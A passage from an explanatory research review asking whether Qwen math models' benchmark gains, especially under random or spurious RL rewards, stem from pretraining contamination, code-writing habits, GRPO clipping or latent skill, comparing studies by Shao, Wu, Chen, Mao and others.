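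Post-training can hide recall almost completely. Given the first 60% of each AMC problem, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 48.2% of the problems, and the post-trained Qwen3-14B completed none. Post-training probably taught the model to respond to an unfinished question instead of finishing it, and is unlikely to have erased all those problems. Given the same share of each problem, the post-trained model still correctly answered 9.6% of AMC problems and 24.8% of MATH-500 problems. A chat template has a similar effect on base models.

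For Llama-3.1-8B, answer accuracy provides almost no evidence about leakage. The model correctly answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 problems when it saw them in full without a template, so its 2.4% accuracy on partial problems isn't evidence of a clean corpus. Its low completion rate is better evidence, but only against strong recall. Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments showed that a few copies of a problem may have little visible effect, so a model could contain traces of many problems that this test can't detect. Kocyigit and Yildirim's results suggest that reinforcement learning can sometimes restore an advantage from contamination that had faded.

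### Searching the text directly

When a pretraining corpus is public, researchers can search it for benchmark problems. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text so that they could find any exact string in seconds. The index covers two pretraining corpora, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and three web crawls from early 2025. To check a benchmark question, they took the 50-character stretch starting at each word, and they called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of these stretches appeared somewhere in the corpus.

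By this measure, 0.6% of MATH-500 was dirty in the Pile, which has a 2020 cutoff, and 3.2% in DCLM-baseline, which has a 2022 cutoff. Three problems (0.6%) were dirty in one web crawl and 39 (7.8%) in the next. A benchmark's exposure thus depends heavily on which pages a crawler collects. AIME 2024 was absent from the two older corpora, which predate the exam, but three of its 30 problems were dirty in the first 2025 crawl. Across all the benchmarks searched, most dirty questions appeared with their answers.

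These shares are far below the 54.6% of MATH-500 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed. One reason may be that Alibaba collected much more mathematical text than a general crawl contains. Another is that exact search works badly for mathematics. In the $2^{24}$ problem, the longest run of plain words is about 30 characters, so every 50-character stretch includes part of a formula. A web page that wrote the formulas without the dollar signs used in MATH would match none of these stretches, so the problem would count as clean. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss copies with small textual differences.

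Builders of open mathematical corpora also search for benchmark problems to remove. *MegaMath* (2025), a collection of 371 billion tokens, reports removing about 0.01% of its documents because they shared 13 consecutive words or symbols with at least one of 12 benchmarks. The collection has about 215 million documents, so roughly 20,000 were removed. MATH has only 5,000 test problems, so even a small share of contaminated documents can include a large share of a benchmark.

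### What developers have disclosed

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the Qwen mathematical data. It describes a pretraining corpus of more than a trillion tokens, drawn from web pages, books, code repositories, encyclopedias and exam questions. Earlier Qwen models also extracted and refined question-and-answer pairs from this material and wrote new ones, which could spread a leaked problem in altered wording.

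The report describes a filter meant to keep test problems out of the training data. It removed text that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test problem and had a longest common subsequence ratio above 0.6. The report gives GSM8K and MATH as examples of the benchmarks used to filter pretraining text, and a longer list for post-training data that includes AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. It therefore doesn't establish that the pretraining filter covered AIME 2024 or AMC 2023. The filter did cover MATH, yet the resulting base model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from partial prompts. Either many copies of those problems got past the filter, or the model had already learned them in general pretraining.

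The Alibaba report also notes that some problems in MATH's training and test sets are very similar. One training problem asks for the remainder when the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 is divided by 8, and a test problem asks the same with 9. In another pair, Krista doubles her savings every day until they pass $2 in one version and $5 in the other. Yang's team used a filter to remove such training problems. Chen and colleagues cite these examples as an admission of possible contamination, but the report presents them as problems the filter caught.

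Other developers disclose similar precautions. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek removed any text segment that shared a run of ten words with an evaluation benchmark. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a corpus of 133 billion tokens, instead compares numerical representations of the corpus's documents with those of four benchmarks, including MATH and GSM8K. All these checks are meant to protect test scores, not to keep out problems later used for reinforcement learning.

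### The problems used for reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues argue that DeepScaleR, a widely used training set, is clean for Qwen2.5-Math. They point out that researchers have observed contamination in this model only on test sets, and that DeepScaleR's sources (AMC, AIME and two other collections) don't appear among the data sets Alibaba lists for the model.

However, the list describes the data for supervised fine-tuning, which produced the Instruct models, while Chen's team trained the base model in their main experiments. The relevant list for that model is the pretraining list, which names broad types of source such as web pages and exam questions. Even the fine-tuning list overlaps with DeepScaleR's sources. It includes NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 competition problems with solutions, which Wu and colleagues cite as the source of their AMC and AIME test problems.

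The recall results give further reason to doubt that DeepScaleR is free of contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 42.2% of the AMC test problems and some AIME 2024 problems, even though that exam was only about seven months old when Alibaba released the model. Websites have had much longer to copy the older contests in DeepScaleR, so the model probably recalls some of those problems too.

It is much less clear how much of DeepScaleR was in the base models' pretraining data. The AIME had only 960 problems between 1984 and 2023, less than 3% of DeepScaleR's 40,000, and the AMC probably contributed a few thousand at most. The rest come from the other two collections, and none of these studies tested whether models could recall problems from those. The results also suggest that a model would earn less reward from leaked AIME problems than from leaked AMC problems, because on AIME 2024 the model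 often recalled the question but didn't get the answer right.

The evidence of contamination is stronger for the training half of MATH, which researchers also use for reinforcement learning. It comes from the same competitions as the test half and has the same format, and people who copy the data set to a public repository usually copy both halves. A model that can complete more than half of a random sample of the test problems has very likely memorized many of the training problems too. Filters that target only test problems would leave the training problems in the pretraining data.

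No published study appears to have run the partial-prompt test on DeepScaleR or the other main public training sets, such as DAPO-Math, NuminaMath, Big-Math and Skywork-OR1. The searches of open corpora by Xu and colleagues covered only benchmarks. The partial-prompt test would take little compute compared with a training run, since it needs only one short output per problem at each truncation point. Researchers would have to report the results separately for each source. They would also have to include new problems in the same style, so that they could subtract the completions that a model gets right by guessing.

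## Why did random rewards raise scores on old benchmarks but not on new problems?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the benefit of random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam newer than the model. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model was recalling leaked test problems, while Shao's team attributed the gains mainly to the model's habit of writing solutions as code.

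### What a coin toss cannot teach

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the problem about Tom's marbles, and two of them end in the correct answer, 7. If a coin toss decides each reward, a solution that ends in 7 is as likely to score 1 as one that ends in 15. GRPO compares each score with the group's mean, so the advantage averages zero for both correct and wrong solutions. This is true even if the model is usually right, because most of the penalised answers are then right too. All eight tosses land the same way less than 1% of the time, so nearly every group changes the model, but the change doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

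If test scores rise when rewards are random, the rewards can't have taught the model the answers or any new mathematics. The model must already have known the answers or been able to work them out, and training must have made it more likely to produce them. The gain could still come from existing skill, recall or better use of the answer format. Shao's team attributes the systematic part of the change to GRPO's limits on step size, which favour text that the model already tends to write.

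These experiments don't test premature saturation directly. When each reward is a fair coin flip, the average training reward stays near 0.5 throughout training, so it can't climb and level off. The test score rises instead, and the problems suspected of leaking are test problems.

### Five rewards for the same model

Shao and colleagues trained the model on DeepScaleR for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers per problem, and changed only the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1. With Qwen's own template, the model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

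| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The untrained model's most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Anything inside a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding incorrect answers still favours largely sound reasoning, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones. They also suggest that it favours readable answers, since a solution must state one to earn the reward. The random reward is a cleaner test because it favours neither.

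The score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a random reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001. At 0.001, about 98% of groups contain no rewarded answer and so contribute nothing to the update. When the chance was zero, the model didn't change, as expected.

Other model families responded very differently from Qwen. The OLMo-2 models' scores stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones, while the Llama models' scores rose little or fell. This fits the leakage account, since the Qwen models can complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening words and Llama-3.1-8B can complete very few. But the families also differ in mathematical training and in how they write solutions, so comparing them can't identify the cause.

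### A habit of writing code

Before reinforcement learning, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, which the model could not run. For example, when asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, then its supposed output, 10.816653826391969, and gave the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The model was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without.

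Training made the habit more common. With most of the rewards, the share of answers containing code reached about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly but peaked at 95.6%. With correct rewards it rose quickly and then gradually fell, as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever a model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefits because it usually writes code, and its answers are more often correct when it does. OLMo-2-7B and the Llama models wrote no code, so there was no such behavior to strengthen. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but it scored 39.9% with code and 61.5% without.

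Shao's team also deliberately changed how much code the models wrote. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another run, the team rewarded any answer containing the word "python". After 20 steps, more than 99% of the Qwen model's answers contained code, and its score had also improved.

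Discouraging code gave mixed results. When the format reward applied only to answers without Python, it no longer helped. The incorrect reward with the same restriction still produced its full gain on MATH-500, but its gains on AMC and AIME shrank. So code is not the whole explanation. Shao's team also found that rewarding answers for avoiding repetition raised the model's scores. They did not report results for a random reward that excluded code, which would have tested their explanation of the random reward's effect most directly.

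Their breakdown of the random-reward run does show where the gain came from. After 150 steps the model had reached 65.0%, or 78 more correct answers out of 500 than at the start. The percentages they give imply the following counts:

| Style before and after training | Problems | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, then code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Code both times | 268 | 164 | 155 |
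| Code, then ordinary language | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Ordinary language both times | 33 | 15 | 31 |

Of the 78 extra correct answers, 64 came from problems where the model switched to code. On problems where it used code both before and after training, it did slightly worse after.

This ties the gain closely to the switch to code, but it doesn't show how the model gets the answer once it is writing code. Recall and code reasoning can occur together, as they probably did in the AIME 2024 solution where the model made up the program output, 601. If the pretraining text contained leaked problems with Python solutions, switching to code could lead the model to recall those solutions.

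Shao's team has some evidence that the model really calculates. It still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, and it could predict program outputs to many digits. But when they retold the problems with a different story, the model stopped using code. They conjecture that its pretraining data contained many worked solutions in code, which could explain a general skill, a set of memorised solutions, or both.

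### The same rewards on a newer exam

On AIME 2024, the random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, the format reward by 10.3 and the correct reward by 15.3. On AIME 2025, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues included the 2025 exam to control for the risk that the models had seen similar problems in pretraining. They speculate that its questions are less similar to what Qwen learned in pretraining, so rewards that only bring out existing knowledge no longer help. That knowledge could be a technique or a stored answer, so their explanation doesn't rule out contamination. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, says the gains come from strengthening habits such as code reasoning. It adds that large gains from random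 rewards need not reflect better capabilities, and it doesn't mention contamination.

The comparison is fairly good because it uses the same trained models on both exams. But each exam has 30 problems, so a gain of 10.2 points is only about three more correct answers.

### Problems made by a random generator

Wu and colleagues tested two competing explanations. Either leaked test problems let Qwen retrieve stored answers, or Qwen's mathematical ability is strong enough for it to benefit even from noisy updates. They reasoned that if ability were the cause, spurious rewards should also work on new problems.

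They repeated the MATH-500 experiments with the setup Shao's team had used. Random and incorrect rewards again raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but gave little or no benefit to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then wrote a program, RandomCalculation, to generate arithmetic problems that no model could have seen.

The program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It builds longer expressions by joining two shorter ones with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and each join counts as one step. A five-step expression might therefore combine a three-step and a one-step expression. Wu's team generated 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

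$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

and its answer is 8586.00036544592. An answer this long would rarely match exactly, so a 0/1 reward would give the model almost nothing to learn from. Wu's team used a continuous reward instead. If $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ is the reference answer, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

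where Wu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-6}$ to avoid division by zero. Half of the reward depends on the absolute error and half on the relative error. In the example, an answer of 8,586 earns 0.9998, although it leaves out the entire middle term. An answer of 8,587 earns about 0.50, and a rough estimate of 9,000 still earns 0.48.

Wu's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for validation. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the level the untrained model reached with the best of 16 attempts. Two runs with random rewards were unstable. They brought at most slight gains on five-step problems, which Wu's team attributes to the model learning the answer format, and these gains largely faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding the model's most common wrong answer gave similarly poor results.

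They also tried an inverted reward, which subtracts the correct reward from 1, and performance collapsed quickly. This result has little bearing on leakage, because Wu's team didn't test an inverted reward on MATH-500 for comparison. They did test an incorrect reward there, but it favours one plausible mistake, whereas an inverted reward trains the model to be wrong.

Wu and colleagues conclude from these runs that strong mathematical ability can't be the explanation and that contamination is the main one. Training with the correct reward did raise scores on the new problems, which supports this conclusion because it shows that the model had room to improve on them and that the training setup worked.

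### Comparing answers before and after training

Wu's team also used ROUGE-L, the measure of shared word order from the partial-prompt test, to compare the text of the model's solutions before and after training. A score of 1 would mean the solutions were identical.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Five-step arithmetic | Ten-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
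| Incorrect | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

Solutions to MATH-500 problems changed much less than solutions to the arithmetic problems. In a sample of 100 MATH-500 problems, the model gave consistently high probabilities to the numbers in its answers before and after training with random rewards. On ten-step arithmetic, the probabilities were more scattered, and 0.5 was a typical value. Wu and colleagues take these results as a sign that random rewards make the model retrieve memorised answers, and as evidence against the code explanation.

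Recall would produce stable, confident text, but a model is also confident on easy problems that it can solve. Long arithmetic is likely to produce low overlap regardless, because one early slip changes most of the digits that follow. We can't separate the effect of training from ordinary variation between attempts using the table alone. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two solutions that the untrained model writes to the same problem.

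The overlap of 0.60 isn't strong evidence against the code explanation either. In the random-reward run that Shao's team analyzed, the model kept the same style on 301 of the 500 problems, so one would expect many solutions to look similar before and after training.

### Leakage was not the only difference

RandomCalculation is uncontaminated, but it differs from MATH-500 in several other ways, some of which could explain why random rewards failed on it even if MATH-500 had not leaked into the pretraining data.

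A habit of writing code could help on MATH-500 but not on RandomCalculation, even if neither benchmark had leaked into the pretraining data. In a word problem, writing code may help the model organize its solution. A RandomCalculation problem is already an expression, so if the model copies it into Python, it still has to do all the arithmetic itself because the code is never run.

The difficulty of a problem matters too. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards strengthen text the model already finds very probable, which includes leaked answers but not the numbers in ten-step arithmetic. But this argument applies whatever made the text probable. If the model found a new problem easy, the answer would also be probable, and random rewards should strengthen it too.

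The measure of success also changed, from the share of exactly correct answers to an average with partial credit. In the random runs, a coin flip replaced the partial-credit formula during training, so the formula affected only the measurement. Still, a few points of reward on one test aren't equivalent to a few points of accuracy on the other. The training problems also differed, with the model training on the varied competition problems in DeepScaleR for MATH-500 and on 700 expressions of a single length for RandomCalculation.

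Existing competition tests avoid some of these differences, and several show a similar gap between old and new problems before any reinforcement learning. Wu's team tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B at that stage, with and without its chat template, and averaged the scores over 16 attempts per problem. The last column adds the changes Shao's team reported after training.

| Test | With template | Without template | Difference | Change after spurious-reward training |
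|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.8% | 68.5% | +19.7 | +21.4 (random) |
| AIME 2024 | 11.5% | 18.3% | +6.9 | +10.2 (random) |
| AIME 2025 | 3.5% | 6.9% | +3.3 | −0.4 to +4.5 (all but the correct reward) |
| LiveMathBench | 5.8% | 9.5% | +3.8 | not reported |

Removing the template alone produces a large gain on MATH-500, a moderate one on AIME 2024 and small ones on the two newer tests. Random-reward training seems to recover roughly the performance lost to the template. A nonsensical prompt can have much the same effect. When Shao's team put a paragraph of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text before each question, the untrained model scored 68.8% on MATH-500, only 2 points below its score after training with random rewards.

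The small gains on the newer tests could come from difficulty alone, because a better format helps little when the model can solve few of the problems. But the scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 may be higher to begin with because the problems leaked.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* comes closer to a matched comparison because it tests a spurious-reward model from Shao's team on both MATH-500 and the newer LiveMathBench. Accuracy on LiveMathBench improved only marginally, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests a shared cause that doesn't depend on the content of the reward, such as better use of the answer format. For MATH-500 problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, training also improved its results when it was given only part of the problem. This is more specific evidence of recall, because the missing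 text contained information needed for a solution. LiveMathBench showed no discernible improvement of this kind.

MinervaMath fits the leakage account less well, because spurious rewards changed its scores sharply although the Qwen models could complete almost none of its problems. Such rewards may therefore change scores on an old benchmark without recall. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the question open because the competing studies used different prompts, training settings and models. It lists general model strength as a third explanation, besides code and contamination.

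### A comparison that would isolate leakage

Researchers could isolate the effect of leakage by deliberately leaking some problems. They might write 1,000 new competition-style problems, choose half of them at random, and add those, with solutions, to the last part of a base model's pretraining data. They would then train the model with coin-toss rewards on unrelated problems and test it on all 1,000 with the same prompt and 0/1 scoring. Because the leaked problems were chosen at random, the two halves would be similar in topic, difficulty and format.

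If random rewards only bring out skill or a habit of writing code, both halves should improve by similar amounts. If they bring back stored answers, the planted half should improve more, and the difference would measure how much the leak contributed. The number of planted copies would have to be moderate, since a model that already answered every planted problem correctly could not improve. Researchers would also need several runs with different random seeds, because a single run can show a difference by chance.

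Repeating the experiment on a model such as OLMo-2-7B, which writes no code and normally gains nothing from random rewards, would test whether leakage can produce the effect without the code habit. Gains on the planted problems would show that it can. Kocyigit and Yildirim's pairs of clean and contaminated models already provide much of the setup, so a similar study would mainly need to replace their correct rewards with random ones.

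An easier alternative is to pair old and new problems of equal difficulty from existing exams. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math-7B in September 2024, so every contest since then is new to that model, and researchers could pool several years of exams instead of relying on 30 problems. They could not use the model's own pass rate to judge difficulty, because a leak raises it. The share of human contestants who solved each problem would be a better measure, as would the pass rate of a capable model that predates both sets.

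## Can meaningless rewards help a model that has not seen the problems?

Random rewards can sometimes help a model on problems it has not seen. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues used them to nearly double a Qwen model's score on reasoning problems newer than the model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found even larger gains in some runs, on arithmetic problems generated for the experiment. Stored answers can't explain either result, so random rewards must be able to raise scores in some other way. Researchers have proposed three explanations: a side effect of GRPO's limit on step size, skill that the model has but rarely uses, and a readiness to improve that appears at a certain stage of pretraining or mid-training. These explanations are compatible with leakage, and more than one could apply to the same model.

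### The limit on step size

Shao and colleagues explain the effect of random rewards through clipping, which limits how far GRPO moves the model on the strength of one batch of answers. The limit applies to a ratio for each token,

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the token's probability when the model wrote the answer and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is its probability now. With the usual setting of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a rewarded answer stops pushing a token up once the ratio passes 1.2, and a penalised answer stops pushing it down once the ratio falls below 0.8.

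For a token with a probability of 0.85, the ceiling is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, the clip never stops this token from rising. The floor is 0.68, so the clip can stop it from falling. Coin-toss rewards push the token up and down equally often, but the clip cancels some downward pushes and no upward ones, so the token tends to become even more likely. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a ceiling of 0.024 and soon reaches it. In Chen and colleagues' version of the argument, the largest increase the clip allows is $\varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{old}}$, which grows with the token's existing probability.

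If the clipping account is right, random rewards could strengthen a habit of writing code, a sound method or a memorised answer. The account is therefore compatible with leakage, and clipping could even be the mechanism that leads the model to produce leaked answers.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of clipping by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with coin-toss rewards, both with and without it. They used the same settings as Shao's team, except that their prompt asked for a boxed answer. Clipping was active on about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. MATH-500 scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

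They also calculate that, with these settings, the main training signal is at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction to it. This is less convincing than the runs, because it compares only sizes, and under random rewards the main signal averages out to zero. If the correction were one seventeenth as large but always in the same direction, its accumulated effect would match that of the random main signal after about 17², or roughly 290, steps.

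Other results support the runs without clipping. Mao and colleagues point out that Shao's team itself saw occasional high scores with clipping turned off. In one experiment by Mao and colleagues, no token crossed the clipping limits at any of 27,500 training steps, yet five of the 15 runs with random rewards and groups of four answers gained more than 10 points. None of the 15 runs with groups of eight did. Clipping is evidently not necessary for a gain, although it may contribute to some.

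Clipping clearly does affect how varied the model's answers are. Chen and colleagues found that answers became more predictable during training with clipping and less predictable without it. Scores could rise in either case. Their analysis of a model choosing between two options suggests why. Without clipping, random rewards on average make the model's choices more predictable if it picks its favourite up to about 82% of the time. Above that, they make its choices less predictable, so random rewards don't always strengthen what a model does most.

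The clip also keeps training stable. When Chen's team trained a distilled Llama model without it, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps and then dropped sharply around step 150, when the updates became too large.

### Why a strong model might suffer less

Chen and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call reward misalignment. Coin tosses reward some wrong answers and pass over some correct ones, and the harm depends on how many of the answers are correct. Suppose that $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, and before the division by the standard deviation, the correct answers would have a combined advantage of $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$. The damage $\Delta$ is the part of this total that they lose when coin tosses replace the accurate rewards:

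$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 with eight correct answers, the expected damage is 4 and the variance is 1. With 14 correct answers, the expected damage is 1.75 and the variance is 0.44. A model that is usually right therefore trains more steadily. This matches the finding by Chen's team that models starting near 70% accuracy had much steadier curves than models starting near 50%.

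The formulas explain the steadiness better than the improvement. They are symmetrical, so the expected damage is the same for a group with only two correct answers as for a group with 14. Chen and colleagues prove that the symmetry is only partial, because when most answers are correct, more of the damage comes from correct answers that miss a reward than from wrong answers that receive one. But the expected damage also exactly equals the combined advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers, so coin tosses leave those answers with no advantage on average, whether the model is strong or weak. Under this account, a strong model has less to lose, but that doesn't explain where a gain would come from.

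The distilled Llama is the main test of the idea. Shao and colleagues had found that ordinary Llama models got worse with random rewards. Chen's team tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a stronger version that DeepSeek trained on solutions from its R1 model, and it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that may also have seen MATH-500, didn't improve as much. Chen and colleagues conclude that benchmark contamination does not explain the improvements.

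The small Qwen model suggests that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain. The Llama result can't show that contamination is unnecessary, because Chen and colleagues describe both the model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. The base, Llama-3.1-8B, completed very few MATH-500 problems in the partial-prompt test, so any recall from it is probably weak. The teacher, R1, is a likelier source, because a distilled model learns from its teacher's written solutions, which can include memorised answers. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may also have contributed to the gain. Distilled reasoning models write at length, and a solution that is cut off before its boxed answer scores 0, so learning to finish sooner would raise the score.

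Chen's team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are harder than DeepScaleR as a whole. After 20 passes through the data, its validation accuracy had fluctuated but improved little overall. Two stronger models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, improved steadily at first on the same problems. This fits the idea that a model's strength relative to the training problems affects whether it improves, whatever the reason.

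### A gain on problems newer than the model

Wu, Wang and colleagues provide a much cleaner case. They propose that random rewards work when the model can already do the task reasonably well, a condition they call model-task alignment. Their measure of it is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model writes $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate is

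$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

When two of 16 answers are correct, pass@1 is 12.5% but pass@8 is 77%. Pass@8 therefore detects ability that a single attempt usually misses.

They trained two models on machine-generated logic puzzles and tested them on other reasoning tasks, including KOR-Bench and BBH. KOR-Bench's Operation problems define an unfamiliar mathematical operation for the model to apply, and its Counterfactual problems require reasoning from invented facts. BBH is a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks. For MATH-500, they trained the models on DeepScaleR instead. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

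| Model and test | Before training | Random reward | Incorrect reward | Format reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual | 17.2 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 21.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
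| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 38.6 |

On Operation, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-7B almost half of the gain that correct rewards did. Leakage is very unlikely to be the cause. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete a single Operation problem, even when shown the first 80% of its text. Failed completions alone would be weak evidence, but KOR-Bench also came out in October 2024, a month after Qwen2.5.

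A much better explanation is that Qwen2.5-7B already had plenty of skill it wasn't using. Before training, a single attempt was right 27.2% of the time, but the model's most common answer in 16 attempts was right 46.0% of the time. Training that only made it give its most common answer more consistently would have produced most of the improvement. Wu, Wang and colleagues also trained the model only to be more confident in its own output, with no outside reward, and its score rose to 67.2%. Some of the remaining improvement may come from the answer format, since rewarding the format alone added 10 points.

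Models can also gain from random rewards without a habit of writing code. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote no code on Operation problems before or after training with random rewards, but it still gained 8.8 points. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-7B's share of MATH-500 answers with code rose from 89.1% to 94.2%, and its score rose by 16.7 points. Shao and colleagues had found that this model does worse when it writes code, so the extra code probably didn't cause the gain.

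Model-task alignment is less precise than it sounds. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B did better on BBH than on Operation when judged by single attempts, yet random rewards lowered its BBH score by 12.5 points. Wu, Wang and colleagues use pass@k to classify BBH as a weak match for both models, but they don't set a cutoff that would have let a reader predict this in advance. They also classify the logic puzzles used for training as a weak match, yet random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on them from 1.5% to 10.2%. The table gives one score per condition with no measure of variation between runs, which matters because random-reward runs can vary widely.

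These results show that random rewards can help without leakage. They don't measure how much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from skill, because Qwen has both the skill and the leaked problems on that benchmark.

### Same answers, same coin tosses, different model

Most of this research uses Qwen models, including 44 of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model. Mao and colleagues instead worked mainly with OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have released checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout pretraining and mid-training, so they could study when in its development a model starts to benefit from random rewards.

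The experiment used 1,000 arithmetic word problems generated from templates, 800 for training and 200 for testing. In one problem, Victor buys three pages at $8 each, pays $84 and should get $60 in change. No model could have memorized the answers, but the type of problem was familiar. OLMo-2's mid-training data includes GSM8K's training set and similar material, so a gain on these problems could still come from methods the model had already practised.

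To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it writes, Mao and colleagues took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 problems, and the team assigned rewards by coin toss. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers with identical rewards, so both saw the same wrong answers rewarded and the same correct ones penalised. They repeated the whole procedure 16 times.

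| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Mean gain (points) | Highest final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers. Reward misalignment depends on how many answers are correct, which was the same for both learners, so it can't explain this difference. Something about the model's internal state must matter as well. However, the experiment doesn't refute Chen and colleagues in their own setting, where a model learns from answers it has just written.

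The statistics support a narrower claim than the table suggests. Mao and colleagues planned six comparisons, and only one remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. It compared how much the two checkpoints' scores changed, in either direction, when both learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers. The mid-training checkpoint's scores clearly changed more, but the evidence that they improved more often is weak.

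### Large gains that do not last

In the main experiment, each checkpoint learned from its own answers for 500 steps. A checkpoint from very early in pretraining barely improved with either correct or random rewards. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. At the first mid-training checkpoint, the mean gain from random rewards rose to 26.8 points.

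The eight runs behind that mean split into two groups. From a starting score of 13.5%, four finished between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four finished between 2.5% and 17.5%. Runs from later checkpoints didn't improve consistently. Over the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Of the 96 runs from these checkpoints, 35 reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end. Mao and colleagues extended the experiment to 32 runs at the last checkpoint. Three gained more than 10 points, and 15 fell to 5% or less.

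Coin tosses can produce a positive average even though their pushes cancel out. In the toy model where a logit sets the pass rate, start at 10% and move the logit up or down by 1 with equal probability. The pass rate becomes either 23.2% or 3.9%, and the average of the two is 13.6%. Starting from 90%, the same moves give an average of 86.4%. Mao and colleagues derive a general version for any smooth measure of behaviour $f$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the expected change in one step is approximately

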